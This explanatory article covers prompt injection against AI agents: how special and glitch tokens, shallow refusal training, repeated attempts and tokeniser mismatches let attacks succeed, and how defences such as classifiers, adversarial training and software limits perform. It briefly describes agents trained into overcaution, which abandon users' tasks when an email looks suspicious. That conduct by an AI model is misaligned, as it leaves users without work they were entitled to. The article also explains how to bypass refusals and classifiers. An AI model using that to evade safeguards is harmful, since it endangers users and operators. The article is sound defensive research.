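Players also experimented with special tokens, which are vocabulary entries that mark structure, such as the start or end of a chat message. Only the serving software is supposed to insert them. If a user types the characters that spell a special token, the tokeniser should break them into ordinary tokens. Otherwise an attacker could end the message early and start another that appears to come from the operator.

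OpenAI's chat interface was designed to prevent this. But when a prompt asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to write out the marker that ends a message, the service often returned an error partway through the reply. Toyer and colleagues inferred that the text had a special effect somewhere in the serving pipeline, though they could not tell where. Defenders could use the error to stop attacks. Some attackers imitated the marker that opens a message to make the defender's instructions look like part of something else.

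These effects depend on software faults that developers can fix without retraining the model. Land and Bartolo found related faults in several open models. StarCoder2's vocabulary lacked one possible byte, and its tokeniser replaced any input containing that byte with the marker for the end of a document. Land and Bartolo recommend handling special tokens the same way when building the vocabulary, training the model and running it. Even a model that never followed injected instructions would be exposed if its tokeniser let users insert real markers.

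### How an ordinary token tips a close decision

An added token doesn't have to be rare. Suppose an email assistant has read an injected instruction and has only two candidates for the first token of its reply, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to obey. Obeying trails refusing by 0.2 logits. With two candidates, the softmax formula reduces to

P(obey) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(gap / t)),

where the gap is the refusal's logit minus the obeying token's logit, and t is the temperature. At temperature 1 the assistant obeys 45% of the time. The attacker now adds one token to the email, and this shifts the gap by 0.3 in favour of obeying, which leads by 0.1. The probability rises to 52.5%.

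Under greedy decoding, the same shift takes the assistant from always refusing to always obeying. At a temperature of 0.1, it raises the probability of obeying from 12% to 73%. A tester using greedy decoding would therefore record a single-token bypass, while a tester sampling at temperature 1 might need a great many runs to notice any difference.

Rounding can also change the outcome when two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, but an added token changes the calculation itself. It can affect how the model processes every later token through attention, so it can shift the gap between those scores much further than rounding normally does.

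Tang and colleagues' repair gives a rough idea of how often decisions are this close on ordinary questions, since it changes the tokens but keeps the text. Across four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, it altered 489 questions and changed whether the answer was correct in only 7 of them, so most answers were evidently not close to flipping. Five answers became correct and two became wrong. Tang and colleagues describe those two as borderline cases that flipped because of the slight change in input.

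But an attacker has no reason to choose questions at random. Someone who tries many versions of an injection will keep the ones that nearly work, then look for a token that makes them succeed. Some automated attacks search directly for added text that makes the model more likely to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement, and rely on the rest of the reply to follow from it.

### Why the first words of a reply matter

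Attacks that target only the opening words of a reply work because much of a model's refusal behaviour depends on those words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) studied this in Llama-2 and Gemma, two families of open-weight models. The chat version of Llama-2 began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

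They then took the base versions, which had not been trained to refuse, and inserted the start of a refusal for the model to continue. Llama-2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without this opening, and to 2.1% when its replies began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A few opening words made a base model look almost as safe as one trained to refuse.

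Qi and colleagues also measured where safety training had changed the models. They took prepared harmful answers and, at each position, compared the next-token probabilities of the trained model, P, with those of the base model, Q. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σᵥ P(v) × log(P(v) ÷ Q(v)),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. It was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, so once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the base model would. When Qi and colleagues started the trained models' replies with more and more tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

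These experiments show that the opening tokens had a large effect on refusals in the models tested. The explanation for why training produces this pattern rests more on argument. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write training examples rarely write a reply that begins to help with something harmful and then refuses. Later training on the model's own replies rarely corrects this, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom produces a harmful opening to be penalised. To support this explanation, they trained a model on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. This changed its probabilities at later positions and often made it more resistant to inserted openings, optimised attack text and repeated sampling.

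Later work suggests that the weakness is not inevitable. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state can still carry a strong signal that a reply is harmful, even deep into that reply. Inserting the special tokens that normally open an assistant's message makes the signal much clearer, and a simple classifier can then detect it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with a standard method on three models. Between positions 20 and 100 of a harmful reply, its measure of how strongly training suppressed the unsafe tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The "few tokens deep" finding may therefore not hold for models trained differently.

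None of these studies tested whether this holds for prompt injection. They used requests that a model should refuse no matter who makes them. An injected instruction to forward a document may be acceptable when it comes from the user, and an agent that resists the injection continues with its task without any standard phrase of refusal. The first token can still matter, for example if it determines whether the agent calls its email tool or writes a summary. But it is a conjecture that resistance to injection is concentrated in the first token, as refusals are.

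### Spaces, dividers and other formatting

Formatting matters partly because of how tokenisers work. In many vocabularies, a word with a space before it is a different token from the same word without one, and has its own embedding. A change that readers would barely notice can therefore replace one token with another, or split a word into several tokens.

Tang and colleagues measured the effect of splitting when they tried a cruder repair, deleting the merging rules that produced glitch tokens. Some longer, normal tokens depended on the same rules, so the model now received the same characters as shorter tokens. "Infrastructure", for example, broke into three tokens on Qwen3.8-27B, and the model began to fail the tests of repeating, spelling and counting. After the change, 6.5% of that model's previously normal tokens failed at least one test, as did 9.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

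A stranger case appeared in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Hruss, in *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), reported that a few ordinary words followed by a dash made the model write what looked like the rest of the user's message. Tang and colleagues cite this as a glitch token in a current model, but the trigger contains no obviously rare token. Results varied with the type of dash and between users. Another user got the effect about 70% of the time, and a third failed in more than 30 attempts on Anthropic's consumer website but succeeded through the developer interface.

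The technology blog Austin's Nerdy Things (2026) studied a similar trigger in more than 1,300 calls, with Claude running most of the tests. When the whole message was a Markdown section divider, Opus 5 often wrote an entire story, essay or specification. The replies averaged 1,326 tokens. Ten identical calls produced replies ranging from 17 to 4,867 tokens. The equivalent HTML tag did not have this effect, and when the Markdown divider was one character shorter, the model correctly replied that the message looked empty.

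One proposed explanation was that the serving software was leaking part of its own template into the conversation. To test this, the blogger sent a document header that broke off partway through. The replies continued from the exact word where the message ended, which a fixed template could not do. When ordinary prose broke off in the same way, the model asked for the rest of the message in all 12 attempts. Formatting typical of a file seems to lead the model to treat the user's text as a document to continue. This would fit the finding by Ye and colleagues that models judge where text comes from largely by its style, though nobody has yet confirmed this explanation by examining the model's internal state.

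The effect also depended on the system prompt. With none, the divider led the model to produce a document in 7 to 10 of 12 calls through Anthropic's own interface. With a one-line system prompt explaining that the model was chatting with a user, this happened in 0 of 24 calls. A vaguer line calling the model a helpful assistant made little difference, and the model produced a document in 9 of 12 calls. A test on a model with no system prompt can therefore reveal a fault that a normal chat product doesn't have, and it could also miss one that the product does have.

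Small changes also caused refusals of harmless text. An unfinished title for a numbered maintenance log led to a refusal in all 12 calls. There were no refusals in 12 calls when the number was removed, and only one when "survey" replaced "maintenance". The blogger could not explain this. The cause may be a separate filter, since the service sometimes withheld text that the model had already generated.

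None of this demonstrates a prompt injection. The blogger concluded from a couple of informal tests that the divider did not remove the model's safety training. A commenter on Hruss's post claimed that the fault could get the model past its guardrails, but gave no test results.

### Does the token work alone?

A "single-token bypass" can mean that one token caused the failure by itself, or that it slightly strengthened an injection that was already close to working. In the invented email example, suppose obeying is 3 logits behind refusing with a plainly worded injection and 0.2 behind with a more persuasive one. An extra token that shifts the gap by 0.3 toward obeying puts obeying ahead only in the second case.

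| Injection | Greedy decoding | Chance of obeying at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Refuses | 4.7% |
| Plain, with the token | Refuses | 6.3% |
| Persuasive | Refuses | 45.0% |
| Persuasive, with the token | Obeys | 52.5% |

Most of the injection's success comes from its persuasive wording. With the token filtered out, the injection still succeeds 45% of the time under sampling. Someone who compared only the last two rows under greedy decoding would miss this and conclude that one token broke the defence. To find out what a token contributes, a tester has to run the same injection with and without it, and also try the token on its own.

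The evidence so far suggests that "Artisanlib" strengthens an attack, because players added it to attacks that also told the model what to do. The Markdown divider alone changed Opus 5's behaviour, but the result was a story that no attacker had asked for. Most injections need more than one token because the attacker has to specify an action, such as sending a particular document to a particular person.

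Disruption is an exception, because an attacker who only wants the assistant to fail doesn't need to give it instructions. Land and Bartolo found a single Chinese character that appeared to make GPT-4o end its output. A token with that effect, placed in an email, could by itself stop an assistant from summarising the email.

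## How does a small chance per attempt become a likely breach?

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. The probability that k attempts all fail is then 1 − p multiplied by itself k times, and the attacker's chance of at least one bypass is whatever remains:

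P(at least one bypass) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past a defence, an attacker who makes 90 independent attempts has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all 90 fail is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 0.40.

| p per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
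| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a breach passes one half after roughly 0.69 ÷ p attempts, which is 69 attempts at 1% and about 690 at 0.1%. Cutting p by a factor of ten therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. The extra attempts are a real obstacle if each one costs money or risks exposure, but a small one if a script sends them for free.

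It is fair to assume attempts are independent when someone reruns one attack in one scenario with sampled output and a fresh session each time, since nothing carries over between runs. The assumption fails if the agent remembers earlier attempts or the operator blocks a sender after a few failures. It also fails when an evaluator applies the formula to a rate averaged over many different scenarios, as most published rates are.

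### Why measured curves rise more slowly

Suppose that 10% of an evaluator's scenarios have p = 5% and the rest have p = 0, so the average p is 0.5%. Putting that average into the formula would give a forecast very different from the true result.

| Attempts per scenario | Scenarios actually breached | Forecast from the average p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 9.9% | 39.4% |
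| 1,000 | 10.0% | 99.3% |

The two columns agree after one attempt and stay close for ten. By 100 attempts, nearly all the vulnerable scenarios have been breached, and further attempts go to scenarios that can't be breached. To get the right answer, the evaluator has to apply the formula to each scenario separately and average the results. With more than one attempt, that average is lower than the forecast whenever p varies between scenarios.

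Few real sets of scenarios divide neatly into vulnerable and immune. More often p varies continuously, with some scenarios falling at once and others having tiny probabilities. Take the extreme case in which p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The share of scenarios still unbroken after k attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1 ÷ (k + 1),

so 9 attempts leave 10% unbroken and 99 attempts leave 1%. Each scenario's own chance of surviving shrinks exponentially, but the share of survivors shrinks only in proportion to 1/k, because the survivors are increasingly the hard cases. This is a power law. More generally, if the share of scenarios with p below a small value x is proportional to xᵇ, the unbroken share falls roughly as 1/kᵇ. With b = ½, an attacker needs 100 times as many attempts to cut the number of survivors to a tenth.

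*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) uses this argument to explain why success rates follow power laws over repeated attempts at mathematics problems and jailbreaks. The explanation requires enough scenarios with p very close to zero. If some have a p of exactly zero, the curve levels off below 100% instead of approaching it. A test with a limited number of attempts can't distinguish a scenario with p = 0 from one with p = 1 in 100,000.

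### What changes between attempts

"100 attempts" can mean sending one text 100 times, sending 100 different texts, or revising a text 100 times in response to what the model did. Each gives a different curve for the chance of at least one breach as the number of attempts increases.

Even when output is sampled, an attacker has a better chance of a bypass by switching texts than by resending one, because that one text may never work. Suppose that, against one email assistant, 10% of an attacker's texts have p = 5% and the rest never work (the figures from the table above, applied to texts instead of scenarios). An attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 100 times has a 9.9% chance of a bypass. One who picks a text at random for each of the 100 attempts has a 39.4% chance.

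If the attacker learns from the responses, p rises over the attempts and the formula underestimates the chance of a breach. VentureBeat reports a jailbreaking example in which the testing company Promptfoo found that its success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacks ran over several turns of conversation.

The main published tests of injection differ in this respect, though they all speak of attempts.

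| Test | Attempts | What varies between attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2025 | 25 | Only the model's output, as the attack is repeated |
| Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark | 1, 10 and 100 | The text, from a fixed collection |
| Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark | 1, 10 and 15 | The text, from a fixed collection |
| Shade on Opus 4.5 | 1 and 200 | The text, which the attacker refines |
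| Shade on Opus 5, coding | 200 | The text, from an attacker trained on earlier models |

Gray Swan is a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, and Shade is its automated attacker. The last row needs some care because Anthropic describes Shade as adaptive, but in the coding tests Gray Swan trains it on the same scenarios against older Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the new one.

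### The 2025 results

CAISI's agent-hijacking tests come closest to measuring the effect of repetition alone. Making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every case had a 57% chance of success per attempt, the chance of 25 straight failures would be less than one in a billion (0.43²⁵), and the average would have reached practically 100%. So the cases must have differed a great deal. In many, the attack succeeded on the first attempt, in some it took several, and in about a fifth it failed all 25 times. Retrying increased the risk, but a large part of it was already visible on the first attempt.

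According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against the model, which Anthropic released in November 2025, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

The gap is small at ten attempts and large at 100, as in the invented example. Schaeffer and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is 3.06 at one attempt, 1.09 at ten and 0.46 at 100. It falls by a factor of 2.8 for the first tenfold increase in attempts and 2.4 for the second. A strict power law would give equal factors, so the data roughly fit one. If the value fell by a factor of 2.4 again, 1,000 attempts would succeed about 82% of the time. But the data would fit equally well if a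 third of the scenarios were immune, which would cap the success rate at 67%. Three data points are too few to tell which is right.

The Decoder also doesn't specify which version of the benchmark its figures come from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 charts one version with only indirect injection and another that adds direct injection and jailbreaks. Success rates were higher in the combined version. The figures don't describe ordinary attacks in either case, because Gray Swan chose texts from a public contest that had worked on several models.

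Shade, which could refine its attacks, did worse against Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. With the model's extended thinking switched on, 0.3% of single attempts succeeded, and 200 attempts breached 10% of scenarios. If the attempts were independent, 200 would be expected to breach 45%. Against the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.7% of single attempts succeeded and 200 attempts breached 70% of scenarios, whereas independent attempts would be expected to breach all of them. The newer model's advantage therefore shrank against a persistent attacker, from a factor of about 60 on one attempt to 7 on 200.

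### The interface matters

Some of the variation between scenarios comes from how the agent acts on the world. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, with 200 attempts per scenario. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, Shade succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts and breached 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts (57.1% with extra safeguards). Averaging the two environments would not give an accurate p for either.

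If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, a scenario would almost certainly be breached within 200 attempts, yet more than a fifth of the computer-use scenarios were not. The 78.6% breach rate matches 11 breaches in 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests used 14 scenarios. If these tests did too, three scenarios were never breached, so vulnerability also varied widely within one interface.

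Graphical computer use has remained the weaker environment in some later tests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (October 2026) reported that most of Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining vulnerability on a Gray Swan benchmark was in graphical computer use, although the model largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in both coding and computer use.

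### Opus 5: few successes, in few places

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives both kinds of attack success rate: the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. The two together show how concentrated the successes were. In the coding test, Shade made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of them worked. If every scenario had shared that p, the expected number breached would be

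40 × (1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰) ≈ 27.

Shade breached 13. The same calculation gives even wider gaps for Anthropic's other two tests of Opus 5. All three tests used extended thinking and no additional safeguards.

| Environment | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Breaches predicted from the average | Scenarios breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
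| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 41 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

In computer use, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. The attack worked about 7.5% of the time in that scenario and never in the other 13. The average is therefore far too low an estimate of the risk for a product that resembles the weak scenario, and too high for one that resembles the others. In the browser test, where an attacker had only ten attempts per scenario, about 48 attempts succeeded in 11 scenarios, an average of more than four each.

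The two rates can also rank models in opposite orders. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 computer-use attempts against that model and 5 of 2,800 against Opus 5. The 2 successes against Fable 5.1 were in different scenarios, while all 5 against Opus 5 were in the same one, so Fable 5.1 had a lower success rate per attempt but a higher one per scenario. Anthropic considers the difference indistinguishable from noise.

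### Opus 5 and its rivals on the Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic now compares companies' models using Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which draws on attacks from public contests. It dropped the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because recent Claude models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. The table gives rates from the July version of the new benchmark and from the larger version in the Fable 5.1 card. The last column applies the formula to the rounded single-attempt rate, so its figures are approximate.

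| Version | Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Larger | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Larger | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Larger | Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

One attempt on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts on Opus 5. The most resistant non-Claude model in July was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. In the larger version it was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, while most other companies' models were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protection specific to injection and the rivals through their public interfaces, which may have had extra safeguards. This difference is therefore unlikely to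 have favored Claude, though the results come from Anthropic, whose models did best.

The Claude curves lie close to the independent forecast, but their scenarios may still differ from one another. When p is small and there are only 15 attempts, the chance of a breach is nearly 15 times p however the successes are distributed, just as the two columns of the invented example nearly agreed at ten attempts. A plateau would appear only with many more attempts.

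Opus 5's 15-attempt rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8% between the two versions. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and had begun testing with Anthropic's general safety classifiers switched on. These classifiers pass some requests to an older model. The low rates are also based on very few successful attacks. Fable 5.1's rates came from 5 successes in 7,124 runs, so a handful more would have changed them substantially.

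Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, states that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI scored GPT-6 Sol at 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection.

If the second figure means that 2.87% of single attempts succeed, it doesn't show how much risk a persistent attacker poses. Twenty-five attempts would breach about 52% of scenarios if every scenario had the same 2.87% chance of failing per attempt, but only 2.87% if that share of scenarios failed every time and the rest never did. Without results for more attempts or a breakdown by scenario, a customer can't tell where GPT-6 Sol falls between 2.87% and 52%.

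### A better attacker changes p itself

The formula can use the results of a few attempts to predict the results of many, but only for the same attacker. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic retested Opus 5 on the 40 coding scenarios, again with extended thinking and 200 attempts per scenario.

| Test of Opus 5 | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached |
|---|---|---|
| Shade, July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
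| Shade, with some requests passed to Opus 4.8 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, with some requests passed to Opus 4.8 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |

The second row reflects a change in the test, which for the first time included a feature of Anthropic's products. When a classifier flags a request for cybersecurity misuse, the software passes it to Opus 4.8, an older model that is easier to hijack. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests in that test. In the test of Fable 5.1, it answered 95%. The attack succeeded on 9.26% of all attempts in the Fable 5.1 test, but on none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard against cybersecurity misuse had raised the success rate of prompt injection. It also made p vary with which model answers, and an attacker can't see that variation.

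For the third row, Gray Swan had trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The success rate per attempt rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, and Anthropic reports that these attacks worked against both Opus 5 and the older model. Putting a larger k into the formula would not have predicted this increase. At 2.68% per attempt, the original Shade would have needed about 88 independent attempts to match the stronger version's success rate on a single attempt.

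Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, not a forecast of real attacks. Gray Swan had optimised it on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, so some of its success probably came from that tuning, and it might do worse against an unfamiliar product. Even so, the July figure reflected the limits of one attacker as much as the strength of the model.

A configuration error also distorted some of the July results. Gray Swan found that its Claude 5 runs labelled "without thinking" had allowed the models to think. With the setting corrected, computer-use attacks on Opus 5 without thinking succeeded in 3.57% of attempts and in 4 of 14 scenarios, compared with 0.39% of attempts and one scenario in the July card.

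### Do real attackers get 200 attempts?

Anthropic argues that tests like these are harsher than real conditions. In the tests, the attacker optimises against the exact scenarios it will face and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and every retry gives the defender another chance to notice them.

This is a good argument about an attacker with one target. A criminal who wants a particular executive's AI assistant to forward a contract doesn't know its system prompt, tools or what else is in the inbox, and usually can't see why an attempt failed. Sending 200 strange emails to one person would also attract attention. For this attacker, the success rate after one or ten attempts is probably a better guide than the rate after 200.

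Detecting repeated attempts is a weaker defense against an attacker who can rehearse. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial assistant, connect it to their own inbox and attack it. The provider might notice, but the victim would not, and the attacker could use 200 attempts to find the most effective text and send the victim only that one. Rehearsal helps more when the victim's setup resembles the attacker's, which is likely for a mass-market product with default settings and less likely for a company's custom agent.

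An attacker can also spread the attempts across many agents instead of retrying on one. In the same system card, Anthropic warns that one text on a public web page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that reads it. Each agent that reads the text counts as one attempt. If an injection's average chance of success is 0.2%, Opus 5's single-attempt rate on the July benchmark, and 10,000 agents read it, the expected number of breaches is 20.

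Differences between scenarios limit an attacker who keeps trying one inbox, but not one who spreads attempts across many. Suppose again that 10% of inboxes have p = 5% and the others have p = 0. An attacker who picks one inbox and tries 100 times will probably pick an immune one, so the chance of a breach is only 9.9%. An attacker who sends one email to each of 1,000 inboxes reaches about 100 vulnerable ones and can expect five breaches. That is the same number as if every inbox had p = 0.5%, because the expected total depends only on the average p.

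A mass attack has its own limits. A text that doesn't work against a given model will tend to fail in every inbox that uses that model, so the results for different inboxes aren't independent. The benchmark rates also come from attacks chosen because they worked on several models, in scenarios where the injected instruction had something harmful to trigger, so an ordinary spammer would probably do worse. Sending identical text to thousands of people also makes it easier for an email provider to spot and block. But each user sees at most one odd message, and some agents may already have acted on the text by the time the provider recognises it.

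## Which defences depend on a model's judgement, and which do not?

A defence against prompt injection can lower the chance that an attempt succeeds or limit the harm a successful attempt does. Warnings in the system prompt, special training and guardrail classifiers all lower the chance. Each relies on a model to recognise a hostile instruction, so any attempt may still succeed. Ordinary software can limit the harm by blocking an action even after an injection has fooled the model.

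In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared defences of all these kinds on AgentDojo, a public test bed in which an agent handles simulated office work, workplace chat, travel and banking. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, against five sets of pre-written injections, each covering 420 pairs of a user task and an attacker's task. The table shows the averages.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks finished under attack | User tasks finished with no attack |
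|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Marking off untrusted text | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after it | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| Prompt Guard (a classifier) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL (limits in software) | 1.7% | 37.0% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE (training on attacks) | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

PIPETTE is the researchers' own method, and the injections were fixed texts that did not adapt to any defence.

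### Warnings in the system prompt

The simplest defence is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model to treat emails as information and never as commands. The operator can also put markers around untrusted text, or repeat the user's request after it. These defences only add tokens to the sequence. In the invented example where the logit for obeying was 0.2 below the logit for refusing, a warning might widen the gap to 2. At temperature 1, this would reduce the chance of obeying from 45% to 12%, but a better-worded injection could narrow the gap again.

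In the AgentDojo tests, marking off the data reduced the success rate of injections that simply told the model to ignore earlier instructions from 25.2% to 17.4%. It had almost no effect on injections that imitated the markers of a chat message (46.2% without it, 45.7% with it). Repeating the user's request reduced the success rate of these injections to 17.4%, perhaps because the request then came last in the model's input.

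OpenAI advises users of its browser agent to ask for specific tasks, because an open-ended request, such as one to deal with the inbox, makes it easier for hidden text to steer the agent.

### Training the model to resist

Developers can train a model to follow the intended ranking of operator, user and outside text, as OpenAI did with its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The model learns this ranking as a tendency, so the training, like a warning, changes the probability that an injection succeeds. In a test by He et al., an automated attacker that could revise each injection up to 248 times hijacked gpt-oss-20b on 37 of 40 tasks. They had no copy of the model without this training, so the test doesn't show how much the training helped.

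In adversarial training, the developer collects injections that work, then trains the model to ignore them and finish the user's task. OpenAI uses another model to attack its browser agent. The attacking model tries a draft injection in a simulator, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the draft. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker has an advantage over real ones.

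Retraining a model on more attacks doesn't always make it more resistant. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that an attack tool called PISmith found 7,132 working injections against Qwen3-4B, while another, RL-Hammer, found 4,282. After the model was retrained on PISmith's collection, the most effective of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 after retraining on RL-Hammer's. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups tested. Zorz and colleagues think both tools kept rewording a few tricks, so thousands of examples taught the model to resist only a few kinds of attack. Their own attack tool earns an extra reward when it succeeds with a strategy it hasn't used before.

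Training can also make an agent too cautious. An agent that gets a single score for a whole run may learn to give up whenever an email looks suspicious, which stops the attack but leaves the user's work undone. PIPETTE therefore trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest data tries to redirect it and whether the action serves the user's request. It also scores individual tokens. For each token y that the agent wrote, the software calculates

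r(y) = log( P(y | told to ignore the injection) ÷ P(y | told to obey it) )

and training favours tokens with a high r. Basic training on the attacks had already cut the success of the chat-marker injections from 46.2% to 3.6%. The checks and the token scores brought it down to 1.4%, but their main benefit was to usefulness. The share of user tasks finished under that attack rose from 45.5% to 58.1%.

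### How a guardrail classifier decides

A guardrail classifier is a separate, usually much smaller model that reads an email before the agent does. It scores how closely the text resembles an attack, and software blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless mail.

Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the documentation for a free classifier with 86 million parameters, shows how much the choice of threshold matters. On one common measure, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, the classifier improved only from 98.7% in its first version to 99.8% in its second. But at a threshold that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless texts, the first version caught 21.2% of attacks and the second caught 97.5%. The first version must have given a few harmless texts very high scores,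 so a threshold high enough to spare 99% of harmless texts let most attacks through. Meta credits the improvement to a training penalty for overconfident predictions on harmless prompts.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for an inbox. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 emails contain an injection and Meta's figures apply to email. The classifier would catch nearly all 10 but also block about 1,000 harmless messages, roughly 100 for each attack. With a higher threshold, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more injections.

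Meta's 97.5% also comes from a private test of jailbreak prompts. On AgentDojo, with the threshold set so that the agent lost 3% of its usefulness, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model prevented 81.2% of attacks, compared with 22.2% for the best competing classifier.

A classifier doesn't sample its verdict, so resending a blocked email gains almost nothing, but an email that gets through once will get through in every inbox that uses the same classifier and threshold. If a blocked email scored close to the threshold, a trivial edit can get it through, just as a retry can with a model that samples its output.

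### What classifiers overlook

Prompt Guard 2 labels a text as malicious only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped a label that covered any embedded text a model might follow by accident, because it was too broad to be useful. The team-building email that Zverev and colleagues used is harmless by Prompt Guard 2's definition, although the model they tested followed it.

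Classifiers trained on known attacks also depend on how an attack is worded. In the comparison by He and colleagues, Prompt Guard stopped every injection in two of the five sets. In two others, 20.0% and 31.2% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 27.4% and 41.9% with no defence. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A trained classifier handles rewording better than a list of phrases does, but these results suggest it has a milder form of the same weakness.

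Using different tokenisers for the classifier and the main model creates another weakness. The same email may reach the main model as familiar words and the classifier as unfamiliar fragments. Researchers, including Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) in *TokenBreak*, have reversed classifiers' outputs by making very short additions to text that the main model could still understand.

The choice of tokeniser can close much of this gap. Schulz and colleagues tested nine classifiers for injections, spam and toxic text, and none of the three with Unigram tokenisers changed its verdict. A Unigram tokeniser picks the most probable way to split a whole word, instead of building up or matching pieces in a fixed order. This doesn't protect against every manipulation of tokens, and it doesn't make a classifier good at detection. The Unigram classifier for injections recognised only 35.6% of the original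 attack texts. A byte-pair classifier recognised 62.2%, and the added text reversed about 2% of those verdicts, so it missed far more attacks in their original form than it did because of the added text.

Meta changed the tokeniser in Prompt Guard 2 to resist inserted spaces and fragmented words, and trained the model on attacks that its testers had used against earlier versions. It also recommends further training on text from the operator's own application, since a phrase that is suspicious in a bank's inbox may be routine in a security team's. A developer could also avoid a mismatch between the classifier's tokens and the main model's by training the classifier on the main model's internal state, as *Any-Depth Alignment* did for harmful replies.

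How the software handles flagged text matters as much as whether the classifier flags it correctly. Prompt Guard cut the success rate of injections that imitated chat markers from 46.19% to 0.24%. But the agent completed only 16.19% of user tasks, down from 31.90% with no defence. He et al. explain that when the classifier flags a tool result, the software discards all of it, including harmless data the agent needs. One hostile email could therefore make an assistant lose a whole batch of messages. Removing only the flagged passage would preserve more of the user's data, but could leave part of an injection behind.

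### When layers multiply

Suppose a classifier misses 10% of injections, and an agent obeys 10% of the injections it is sent when nothing filters them. With both in place, the share that succeeds is

P(classifier misses) × P(agent obeys, given that the classifier missed).

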